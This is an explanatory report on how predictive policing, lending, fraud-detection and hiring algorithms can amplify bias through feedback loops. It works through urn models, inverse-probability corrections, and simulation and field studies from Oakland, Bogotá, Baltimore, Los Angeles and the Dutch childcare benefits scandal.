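With two areas, the probability of discarding a record equals the area's current share of patrols. In the urn model, the officer can apply this rule by drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new record only if the two balls have different colours.

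Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, but A gets 80% of patrols. Out of 1,000 visits, 800 go to A and produce 80 discoveries, while 200 go to B and produce 20. The department discards 80% of the discoveries from A and 20% of those from B, which leaves 16 from each. The new data correctly show equal crime, and A's share of the urn starts to fall towards 50%.

This works for any pair of rates. If the rates are λA and λB, an average visit adds

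- λA × x × (1 − x) records for A, and
- λB × (1 − x) × x records for B.

The factor x(1 − x) is the same in both lines, so A's share of new records is λA/(λA + λB), however patrols are currently divided. As new records outnumber the old ones, A's share of the urn approaches that value. This gives the correct 56.7% and 61.0% for the Oakland areas. Where residents also report crimes, the department keeps all the reports and thins out only the discoveries. A's share in the example with rates of 0.1 and 0.3 then rises from 17.7% to 25%.

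The correction is a form of *inverse-probability weighting*, which platforms can also use to adjust click records for what people had a chance to see. The standard version in survey statistics is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*. If an interviewer had a one in ten chance of reaching someone, that person's answer counts for ten people. For the 1,000 visits, the correction divides the 80 discoveries in A by 0.8 and the 20 in B by 0.2. Both results are 100, the number of crimes officers would have found if they had made all 1,000 visits to that area.

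A discovery in A should therefore have a weight of 1/x. Ensign and colleagues' rule keeps it with probability 1 − x, which is 1/x multiplied by x(1 − x). The rule multiplies both areas' weights by this same factor, so each area's share of the weighted total doesn't change. The factor also turns weights above 1 into probabilities, which a department can apply by keeping or discarding whole records. With three or more areas, 1 − x is no longer proportional to 1/x. The department could instead keep each discovery with probability equal to the least-patrolled area's share of patrols divided by the share of the area where the officer made the discovery.

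Discarding loses a lot of data, since the department in the example ignores 68 of its 100 discoveries. It is also slow when the starting data are very lopsided. If Oakland's area 1 were paired with area 3, the rule would at first keep only about one in 88 of area 1's records, and it would take roughly 2,500 visits to bring area 1's share down from 98.9% to 70%. Weighting uses every record, but its estimates can vary widely. If an area gets 10 of 1,000 visits and has a crime rate of 10%, officers have about a 35% chance of finding nothing there, which gives an estimate of zero. If they find two crimes, the estimate is twice the true figure.

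### When the correction fails

Weighting discoveries can't help with an area that officers never visit, because there are no discoveries there to weight. The urn avoids this problem if it keeps its old records, because every area that starts with a ball always has some chance of a visit. Software that sends officers only to the highest-ranked places gives the other areas no chance, so the department would have to send some patrols to them deliberately, a practice called *exploration*.

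The correction also depends on officers finding crime at its true rate. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but officers in A search more people and so find crime on 10% of visits, compared with 5% in B. The uncorrected urn would eventually send every patrol to A. The corrected urn would send two thirds there, because its data can't distinguish the rate of discovery from the rate of crime. The correction stops the officers' bias from growing but doesn't remove it.

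The department also has to know the real chance of each visit. If the software assigns an officer to B but the officer spends half the shift answering calls in A, weights calculated from the assigned shares will be wrong.

### If patrols follow a different rule

The urn sends patrols in exact proportion to past records, and some of its most striking results depend on this. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, analyse urns in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to

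(number of past records)^β.

They had competing companies and technologies in mind, but the same mathematics applies to patrols. The number β sets how strongly past records attract new visits. At 1 it gives Ensign and colleagues' urn. Below 1, the system spreads patrols more evenly than the records, and above 1 it concentrates them more. Their theorems imply the following long-run patrols when only visits produce records:

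| β | Equal crime rates | Rates of 10% in A and 11% in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half to each area | Half to each area |
| 0.5 | Half to each area | 52.4% to B |
| 0.9 | Half to each area | 70.2% to B |
| 1 | A random share that depends on the starting records | All to B |
| 2 | All to one area, usually the one that starts ahead | All to one area, usually A if it starts with well over 52.4% of the records |

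When β is below 1, the starting records, and any bias in them, have no effect on the final shares, and neither area loses all its patrols. A small difference in crime can still produce a larger difference in patrols. When β is above 1, the starting records can outweigh the crime rates, so that the area with less crime ends up with every patrol. In the extreme case, the rule always chooses the area with the most records, so once an area is ahead, it gets every visit and the other can't catch up.

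At a β of 0.5, patrols match the crime rates exactly. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the records settle at a ratio of 1 to 9, because B has three times as much crime per visit and gets three times as many visits. Taking square roots gives a patrol ratio of 1 to 3, the same as the crime rates. A department could in principle get the correct shares this way without discarding any records, but the method relies on the urn's other assumptions and would no longer be exact once residents' reports entered the data.

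A system can also escape the loop by tracking how many officers it sent. In Elzayn and colleagues' model, a district receives several officers, and each finds one crime as long as any remain. If five officers find three crimes, there were exactly three, but if three officers find three, there may have been more. Suppose two districts each average four crimes a day, and one gets ten officers while the other gets two. The recorded crimes will average about 4.0 and 1.9. An urn model would therefore rate the first district as about twice as criminal. An estimator that accounts for the limit of two would give the second district an average of about four, because its officers reach that limit on 91% of days, as expected with four crimes a day on average.

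Elzayn and colleagues prove that their method converges to the right estimates if the daily number of crimes follows a known type of distribution, such as the *Poisson distribution* for counts of independent events. The method also needs at least one officer in every district, so if the calculated allocation would leave a district with none, the algorithm repeats the previous day's allocation. If the department can't assume a type of distribution, any method with a guarantee may have to send each district in turn enough officers to equal half the district's population, which is impractical. The Poisson distribution was a good fit for crimes reported to Philadelphia's police between 2006 and 2016, and the method converged quickly in simulations with those data. But the simulations treated reported crimes as all the crimes that occurred, so they didn't test what happens when residents of some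 districts report a smaller share of crimes.

Crime may not follow a fixed distribution. *Decision making with limited feedback* (Ensign and colleagues, 2018) studied a harder version of the problem, in which crime can vary arbitrarily from day to day. According to Elzayn and colleagues, the paper found methods with *no regret*, meaning that over time their average result becomes about as good as that of the best fixed allocation chosen in hindsight.

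All of these models leave out the main purpose of patrols, preventing crime. *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions* (2020) describes a model in which a district's crime rate depends on its history of patrols. The rate is lowest under constant patrol and highest when officers hardly ever come.

Patrols that prevent crime this way can stop the runaway effect. Suppose that, before patrols have any effect, officers would find crime on 20% of visits to A and 22% of visits to B, and that each area's rate falls by one percentage point for every 10% of all patrols sent there. As B gets more patrols, its rate drops and A's rises. The urn settles when the rates are equal, with 40% of patrols in A and officers finding crime on 16% of visits to either area. If patrols had a much weaker effect, B's rate would stay above A's even when B had every patrol, and the urn would again send all patrols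 to B.

### What counts as the correct share

Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, but a police force could reasonably have a different goal. If it only wanted to catch as many offenders as possible, the runaway result for crime rates of 10% and 11% would be the best one. Sending every patrol to B yields 11 discoveries per 100 visits, compared with about 10.5 when patrols are proportional to crime. The loop would still be unreliable for this purpose, because with β above 1 it can settle on the area with less crime.

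Elzayn and colleagues instead call an allocation fair if people who commit the same crime have roughly the same chance of being caught wherever they live. Whether proportional patrols achieve this depends on how officers find offenders. Suppose two districts have 10,000 residents each, with 1,000 offenders in A and 3,000 in B. If officers could identify offenders perfectly and each caught one, 100 officers in A and 300 in B would catch 10% of the offenders in each district.

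If officers stop people at random, the same 25–75 split is unfair by this standard. Out of 1,000 stops, the 250 in A would reach 2.5% of its residents and the 750 in B would reach 7.5%. Both offenders and innocent people in B would be three times as likely to be stopped as their counterparts in A. Equal treatment would require 500 stops in each district, regardless of how much crime each one had.

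## Predictive policing in simulations and in the field

The modeller sets each area's crime rate in the urn model, but nobody knows the true rates in a real city because many crimes never enter police records. Testing the feedback loop on a city therefore requires estimating the true pattern of crime from another source, and the choice of source limits what the test can show.

### Drug crime in Oakland

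In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac estimated the number of drug users in each square of a grid covering Oakland. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a *synthetic population*, a computer-generated list of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, apart from differences in population density. But neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

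Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records of drug crime for every day of 2011. The algorithm comes from earthquake research and treats crimes as if they could have aftershocks. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give this formula for the expected rate of crime in a square at time *t*:

rate = μ + the sum over past crimes of θω × exp(−ω × time since the crime).

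Here μ is the square's background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. If μ is 0.05 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, one recorded crime immediately raises the forecast from 0.05 to 0.07, and after ten days it has fallen to about 0.057. The formula does not include the number of officers in the square, so a crime that an officer came across on patrol counts the same as one that a victim reported.

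The algorithm would have sent extra police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate for white residents, and to people of other races at 1.5 times that rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all groups. The forecasts in this run had no effect on what the police recorded, so the software absorbed a bias that was already in the police records. Lum and Isaac published no matching racial breakdown of those records, so the run can't show whether the software also amplified the bias.

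In a second run, they increased each day's recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted squares and the rest then grew larger than in the first run.

The 20% increase was an assumption, and it limits the feedback loop. A square that the algorithm targets every day ends up with 1.2 times its original records, while an untargeted square keeps all of its own. By contrast, in the urn model without residents' reports, an area with no patrols adds no records.

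Critics objected that people don't always use drugs where they live, that PredPol trains on crime reports rather than arrests, and that it doesn't predict drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home, and that the Oakland file included crime reports that led to no arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could check the police data against an independent survey. Her best point is that the second run doesn't depend on the survey, since extra records would distort the forecasts even if the original file were accurate. But the feedback loop is probably much stronger for drug possession than for burglary, which victims usually report.

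### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

If software trains only on victims' reports, crimes that patrols discover don't enter its data. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether this makes the forecasts fair. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in the 19 urban districts of Bogotá, Colombia, about whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime.

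In the district of Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims of crime and 13% of them reported it, or 2.3 reports per 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13% were victims and 28% of them reported it, or 3.6 reports per 100 residents. Police records would therefore show more crime per resident in Kennedy, even though Usaquén had more victims per resident.

The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then deleted crimes at random so that each district kept only its reported share. They trained one model like PredPol's on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each model picked as hot spots the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares with the highest predicted crime. The model trained on all the crimes picked about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model trained on reported crimes picked 20% as many hot spots in Usaquén as there really were,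 and 126% as many in Kennedy. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported, needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy for this second model to pick it.

Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth in most districts, but the model often chose the wrong squares. In Usaquén, where 13% of crimes are reported, there is a 25% chance that nobody reports any of ten crimes in a square, and dividing zero reports by 13% still gives zero. A full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, and therefore hundreds of small surveys. Most victim surveys also ask where people live rather than where the crime happened.

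A much simpler model, which averaged each square's recent crimes, gave similar results, so the bias came mainly from the data and not from PredPol's method. The bias also didn't simply follow wealth. Usaquén is one of the richest districts in Bogotá, and the districts with too many predicted hot spots included middle-class and working-class ones.

The simulation had no feedback loop through patrols, but one could still form if policing changed how often people report crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which people the police had stopped were less likely to report later crimes, especially if they were African American or poor. Heavy policing would then reduce an area's reports, which would draw patrols away and leave victims there with less help.

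### Software that exaggerates small differences

In *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) simulated an invented city so that it knew the true crime rates exactly. The simulation began with two neighbourhoods that had equal crime, no reports from residents and a 20–80 split of patrols. When patrols followed the recorded crimes, the split stayed at 20–80. When FRA used *naive Bayes*, a basic machine-learning method for sorting cases into categories, the second neighbourhood had every patrol after about 40 weeks.

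FRA then ran the naive Bayes version ten times, starting each run with patrols divided equally. Every run ended with all the patrols in one neighbourhood, the first in five runs and the second in the other five. This took 75 weeks in some runs and over 400 in one. The method treated random variation in the records as a real difference and allocated patrols accordingly, much like an urn in which patrols concentrate more than the records do. *Regularisation*, a mathematical penalty on extreme predictions, reduced the effect.

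A second simulation had 25 neighbourhoods with equal crime, but the initial records showed 50% more crime in five of them. The software sent most patrols to the neighbourhoods with the highest forecasts. After a year, forecasts had risen for those five and fallen for the others, and the pattern stayed roughly stable in the second year. Even when FRA started with accurate records, the software eventually exaggerated the differences between neighbourhoods.

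FRA concluded that correcting the historical records alone did little to reduce bias, because differences in how readily residents report crime and how readily police observe it keep producing new bias. It also stressed that its simulations were fully automatic, whereas people in a real police force can question or ignore a forecast.

### PredPol against older methods in Baltimore

Police mapped crime hot spots long before machine learning, so a city considering buying predictive software needs to know whether it is worse than the mapping it would replace. Samin Semsar and colleagues compared the two in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, using 207,447 crime records from Baltimore. They tested a version of PredPol's algorithm against *kernel density estimation*, which places a small mound on the map for each past crime and adds the mounds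 together. One density map used the past month of records, as hot-spot policing typically does, and another used at least a year.

The researchers simulated 300 days, starting on 1 January 2019. They combined three choices to make eight settings, and ran each setting 20 times:

- 40 or 400 officers
- crimes that officers detected, with or without residents' reports
- all types of crime, or aggravated assaults only.

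Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, so *k* officers detected it with probability

1 − 0.5ᵏ.

One officer would detect half the crimes, two 75% and five 97%. In the settings with reports, residents also reported 40% of crimes, regardless of where they happened. Each day's detected and reported crimes were added to the file that determined the next day's patrols.

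PredPol did best on average, leading to the detection of the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in their average share of officers in five settings, and the smallest gap in officers relative to crime in six. But its results tended to get worse as the loop ran, and by the last day the long density map was the most accurate method in six settings. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each measure of unfairness grew over the 300 days.

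| Measure | PredPol | One-month map | Long map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven spread of officers across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's unfairness also grew fastest on most measures, and the long density map's usually grew slowest. One likely reason is that PredPol gives recent crimes more weight, so each day's patrols affect its next forecast more. A city that compared the systems over a few months could choose PredPol and find several years later that it had become the less fair option. The simulation was too short to show whether this would happen.

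Some of the apparent improvements may be temporary. The racial measures do not show which group has more police. If Black neighbourhoods start with more officers and the loop moves patrols towards White neighbourhoods, the gap shrinks to zero and then opens in the other direction. In every setting where the racial gap narrowed, patrols were not moving towards the group that started with more police. Real crime also shifted between neighbourhoods during the year, and residents' reports could then pull patrols towards a new area. Amplification therefore rose and fell, whereas the gap in an urn model with fixed, unequal crime rates drifts steadily.

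The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were in the data. Semsar and colleagues call a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of crime. With assault records, nine of the ten neighbourhoods most often over-policed were Black, and the other was Downtown. With records of all crimes, most of the neighbourhoods that PredPol over-policed were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still had more police on average in most of the simulations.

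Those results depend on treating the police data as a complete record of crime. If Baltimore's police had recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods and too little in White ones, heavy patrols in Black neighbourhoods would look proportionate and the same patrols in White neighbourhoods would look excessive. Lum and Isaac could use the health survey to detect this kind of error in Oakland. Semsar and colleagues had no such check, and they acknowledge that their records could come from an already biased system.

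The detection formula also helps explain why settings that spread officers evenly tended to be more accurate. Suppose two neighbourhoods have ten crimes each and share four officers. Two officers in each would detect 15 crimes on average, but four in one would detect only 9.4. Even patrols therefore score well on both fairness and accuracy partly because of this formula. Its 50% chance that an officer detects a given crime also seems far too high for an offence such as burglary, and it makes the feedback loop stronger than it would be on real streets.

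### A trial with real patrols in Los Angeles

Brantingham and colleagues, some of whom helped develop PredPol, had data from police officers who used the forecasts in a randomised trial. The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Each day's map was randomly assigned to come from either the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

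The racial and ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). The total number of arrests in each division also changed little. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled:

| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Crimes, analyst's boxes | Crimes, algorithm's boxes |
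|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 221 | 714 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for unequal days) | 34 | 57 | 485 | 1,021 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 993 | 1,937 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, because arrests per reported crime were similar or lower in its boxes. This explanation is reasonable, but the people who live in those places still see more arrests. In Southwest, arrests of Black people inside the boxes rose from 71 to 158. Some of the other counts are too small to rule out a moderate difference. In Foothill's boxes, for example, police arrested two Black people on analyst days and nine on algorithm days.

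The trial can't show whether repeated retraining makes bias grow. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same streets, so any distortion that algorithm days added to the crime file would still have been there when the analyst next drew a map. Comparing the two kinds of day would therefore cancel out much of the effect. The trial also lasted only 167 to 239 days, depending on the division, and arrests were not an input to the model. It didn't test whether police were fair to begin with. Brantingham and colleagues say that the trial provides no guidance on whether the arrests were systemically biased, and they had no data on stops or searches that ended without an arrest.

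A later study of Indianapolis, led by one of PredPol's founders, estimated that the algorithm would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, that the company had not adopted the change, because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

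### What departments fed the software

PredPol said that it did not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. Azavea, which developed the rival product HunchLab, said that its models covered property and violent crime and relied on victims' reports. If these statements were accurate, crimes that officers discovered would not have entered the forecasts directly, and the version of the urn model that excludes reported crime would describe both systems poorly.

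Departments didn't always follow the vendor's advice. The Markup found that the police in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 PredPol forecasts for drug-related offences, and some departments also used the software for drink-driving and traffic offences. The company replied that it told departments to leave out offences that depend on officers' discretion, but that the departments made the final decision. The discovery loop could therefore form or not depending partly on how each customer set up the software.

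Data from crime reports also depend on the police. FRA notes that the police don't record every crime reported to them, and Akpinar and colleagues mention documented cases of officers discouraging victims from filing complaints. If officers take more reports in places they already consider dangerous, a feedback loop can form even though the data contain no arrests.

### PredPol's forecasts in 38 places

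For *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American cities and counties, dated February 2018 to January 2021. Its partner Gizmodo had found them in unprotected online storage. In 20 of the 38 places, most White residents lived in neighbourhoods that the software targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in only four places and most Latino residents in seven. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software recommended patrols in neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population.

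The overall association was weaker than those figures might suggest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation between the number of forecasts and a neighbourhood's share of residents was 0.16 for Black people, 0.14 for Latino people and −0.26 for White people. PredPol's chief executive said that people had reported more crime in any areas that got more forecasts. The Markup had no independent measure of crime, so it could not check this claim or test whether the forecasts were accurate. It compared neighbourhoods using totals for the whole period, so its analysis shows unequal targeting but not whether the inequality grew as the software took in new data.

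Field records suggest that officers often didn't act on the forecasts, whereas the simulations assume that patrols always follow them. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to fewer than 2% of forecasts, though the records may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, police logs showed that officers spent less than a minute at most of the forecast locations. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrests in a targeted area were about as frequent on days with a forecast as on days without one. If officers ignore a forecast, it can't affect what they discover, so the feedback loop stops.

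Use of these products also changed quickly. Azavea sold HunchLab, PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and 20 of The Markup's 38 departments had apparently stopped using PredPol before January of that year. The forecasts from 2018 to 2021 therefore don't reliably show which products police use in 2026, but some departments have kept using prediction. Semsar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Baltimore's police had used predictive tools since about 2018.

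### How a field study could detect a runaway loop

To detect a runaway feedback loop, a study would have to randomize whole police districts rather than days within a district, because days in the same district share the same crime records. In one group of districts, the software would retrain on everything the police recorded. In the other, it would be trained once and never updated. Both groups would need the same number of officers, who would have to carry location trackers so that researchers knew where they actually patrolled.

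The study would also need an independent measure of crime, since a rise in police records could mean more crime or more police. Anomalies in the records can't show which. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a way to find areas whose records are unusual compared with those of similar areas, but states that this isn't the same as estimating the crime missing from them. Repeated victim surveys could provide the measure. Bogotá's survey reached about 530 people per district, so if 10% of them had been victims, the margin of error would be roughly plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. With 2,000 people per district it would be 1.3 points, which is precise enough to tell whether crime had doubled or only the records had.

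If there is a runaway loop, the gap between recorded and surveyed crime should widen each year in the districts that get more patrols, and widen faster where the software retrains. If the records and the surveys rise together, crime has really increased. For drug possession and other offences without a victim to interview, the study would need a health survey like the one Lum and Isaac used.

Neither the Los Angeles trial nor The Markup's analysis had such a design. Akpinar and colleagues also describe trials in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no significant fall in crime, and in Pittsburgh, where serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. These trials tested whether patrols reduced crime, not whether successive forecasts drifted away from actual crime. In Pittsburgh, officers made four arrests in about 20,000 hot-spot patrols. If patrols elsewhere added as few arrests to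 the records, a feedback loop based on arrest data would grow extremely slowly.

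## Lending, hiring and fraud checks, where many outcomes are never seen

A bank that refuses an applicant usually hears nothing more about them, whereas residents can still report crimes on a street that police never patrol. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because labels exist only for people whose outcomes an earlier decision made observable. Employers have the same problem, since they never see how rejected candidates would have done the job.

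When a lender accepts someone who can't repay, it records the default, which can correct the next version of the model. Refusing someone who would have repaid leaves no such record, so the model tends to keep making that mistake for longer.

### A small group shut out by chance

Suppose a lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default. It breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay, so it lends to a group only if it estimates that at least 80% will repay. Two groups, one small and one large, both have a true repayment rate of 85%. The lender has records of ten past loans to the small group and 100 to the large one.

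The small group passes if at least eight of its ten borrowers repaid. The binomial formula gives a 27.6% chance of exactly eight repayments, 34.7% of nine and 19.7% of ten, or 82% in all, so the group has an 18% chance of failing. The large group fails if 79 or fewer of its 100 borrowers repaid, and the chance of that is only about 7%.

Once the lender stops lending to a group, it sees no new outcomes for that group, so an estimate of 70% stays at 70%. Nobody in this example is prejudiced, and the groups differ only in how many past loans they have.

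The risk is greater if the lender updates its estimate after every loan and stops lending the first time the figure drops below 80%. If a group gains one point for each repayment and loses four for each default, its estimate is at least 80% as long as its total isn't negative. The total rises by an average of 0.25 points per loan, so a group with a long record has usually built up a safe margin, but a group with ten loans starts close to zero. In the long run, the large group has a 15% chance of exclusion and the small group 55%, roughly triple its risk with less frequent retraining.

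A lucky start doesn't last in the same way. A group with a true repayment rate of 70% has a 38% chance of repaying at least eight of its first ten loans. If that happens, the lender keeps lending to the group, and defaults eventually bring its estimated repayment rate below 80%.

Real lenders combine many features, such as income and existing debts, so evidence from one group can help them judge another. The danger remains for people whose combination of features was rare among past borrowers.

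Retraining on accepted applicants can make a model steadily worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that it can produce a model as far from the right one as the model's settings allow, even if nobody's behaviour changes. In their example, which can also be applied to loans, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten are type A and one in ten are type B. The model has one adjustable number, which raises type B's score and lowers type A's by the same amount.

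If the lender could see every outcome, training would set this number to zero and the lender would accept everyone. If the number starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only type B. Those borrowers all repay, so retraining raises the number to its maximum and pushes type A's score further below the threshold. The lender ends up refusing 90% of its good customers and appears more confident in doing so than before. The model is artificially simple because it can't raise both scores at once, so the proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often.

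### Fraud checks reverse the pattern

A benefits office learns whether a claim is wrong only if someone investigates it. When the model wrongly flags a claimant, the investigation creates a record that could correct the model, but there is no such record when it wrongly clears someone. In principle, retraining should reduce excessive suspicion of a group but leave errors hidden among people the office rarely checks.

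This works only if the office accounts for how many claims it checked in each group. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 claims, and 5% of each group's claims contain errors. The office checks 1,000 claims from group 1 and finds 50 errors, then checks 200 from group 2 and finds 10. If it treats unchecked claims as correct, the error rates appear to be 0.5% and 0.1%, and the next model will send even more checks to group 1. Police data leads to the same mistake when crimes are counted without counting patrols. If the office trains only on the claims it checked, both rates are 5%.

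Investigations can clear many of the people an algorithm flags. A Danish algorithm called "Model Abroad" uses nationality to look for people who have left the country while still claiming benefits. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to Amnesty International, 90% of the cases opened because of it were not fraud. That figure doesn't prove bias by itself, because fraud is rare and random checks might find even less of it. A better test would compare how often the checks find fraud for each nationality.

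Even that comparison would be misleading if investigators searched one group's papers more thoroughly or counted a missing signature as an offence only when they already suspected fraud.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a risk model to decide which applications for childcare and rent benefits their staff should check by hand. During the wider childcare benefits scandal, they falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling, and criticised its use of a "self-learning" algorithm that changed without anyone programming the changes.

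A month later, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explained how the model learned. Staff built it from examples of correct and incorrect applications, most of which they had already checked by hand. Each month the model gave every application a risk score from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, without knowing the scores or the reasons for them. The results became new training examples, creating a feedback loop. Over the years staff also reviewed some applications chosen at random, which could reveal errors in applications with low risk scores.

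The model used Dutch nationality as an indicator and raised the risk score of applicants who didn't have it. The ministry said it included the indicator because a criminal group had recently used people from Bulgaria to claim benefits fraudulently, and because staff had found that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. But as the model received more examples of correct applications from these applicants, the indicator lost influence. The tax authorities removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

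On this account, retraining weakened a bias that people had built in, as one would expect when the office sees the outcomes of the people it suspects. The ministry suggests that better help for applicants, including in other languages, may also have reduced their mistakes. But the ministry had an interest in presenting the model favourably, and a smaller weight on nationality doesn't guarantee fairer results. The model also used income, family situation and benefit debts, which could have taken over some of nationality's effect.

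The ministry acknowledged that the 1,000 highest risk scores for childcare benefit over-represented people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes under €20,000. It said this was partly because poorer families receive larger benefits, but that it couldn't rule out bias.

The labels were also unreliable. When applicants didn't send documents, or the office failed to record them properly, staff wrongly reduced the benefit. If they then filed the application as incorrect, the model would have learned from the office's mistake. According to Amnesty International, the authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to find fault.

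Civil servants also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the model's nationality indicator and the use of nationality to look for organised fraud were each discriminatory.

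The government told Amnesty that the data protection authority had not found that staff stopped anyone's benefits because of nationality. Amnesty replied that the model had already treated people unequally by making those without Dutch nationality more likely to be investigated. Amnesty is right about this, because an investigation is a burden even if the investigator is fair.

For many families, the worst harm came after they were selected. The authorities could reclaim all the benefits a family had received because of a missing signature. If someone labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically recorded intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes similar harm in Rotterdam, where small errors by welfare recipients flagged by another model led to cuts, large repayment demands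 and sometimes the loss of all benefits.

On this evidence, most of the blame therefore lies with the people who chose the nationality indicator, searched by nationality and enforced the rules so harshly. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) likewise says that discrimination was central to the system's design from the start. Retraining may still have amplified bias through the other indicators, but the published evidence doesn't show that it did.

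### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

Exploration can work in hiring as well as in policing. An employer explores by interviewing some candidates whom the model would not select. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this approach in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their written applications alone, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

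The researchers trained two models on the outcomes of past interviews. The standard model chose the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The exploring model also gave a bonus to applicants who were unlike those in its training data:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)].

Here x is the list of an applicant's features, x̄ is the average, and V measures how much past candidates varied around that average. The score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval, so it reflects how good an applicant could plausibly turn out to be.

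A simplified model might have a single yes-or-no feature, such as a degree in theatre, which 50 of 1,000 past interviewees have. The average x̄ is then 0.05 and V is 47.5. An applicant with the degree gets a bonus of 1.96 × 0.95/√47.5, or 0.27, and one without it gets 0.01. If their estimated chances of being hired are 10% and 25%, the theatre graduate ranks higher, with a total score of 0.37 against 0.26. If the company interviews another 200 theatre graduates and their estimate stays at 10%, their bonus shrinks to 0.11 and they fall behind. Exploration helps applicants from an unfamiliar group get interviews, but the advantage doesn't last if those interviewed do badly.

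Li and colleagues ran both models on applications from 2018 and early 2019, retraining them after every 100 applicants. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models appear much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but the standard model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. That model learned from the candidates it selected but never selected anyone to gather information.

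The hiring figures are estimates, because nobody got an interview on either model's recommendation. The researchers inferred the missing outcomes from similar applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted talent that the data didn't record. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check for this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. Applicants whom strict recruiters chose to interview were no more likely to be hired than those whom lenient recruiters chose, which suggests that the recruiters had no such skill.

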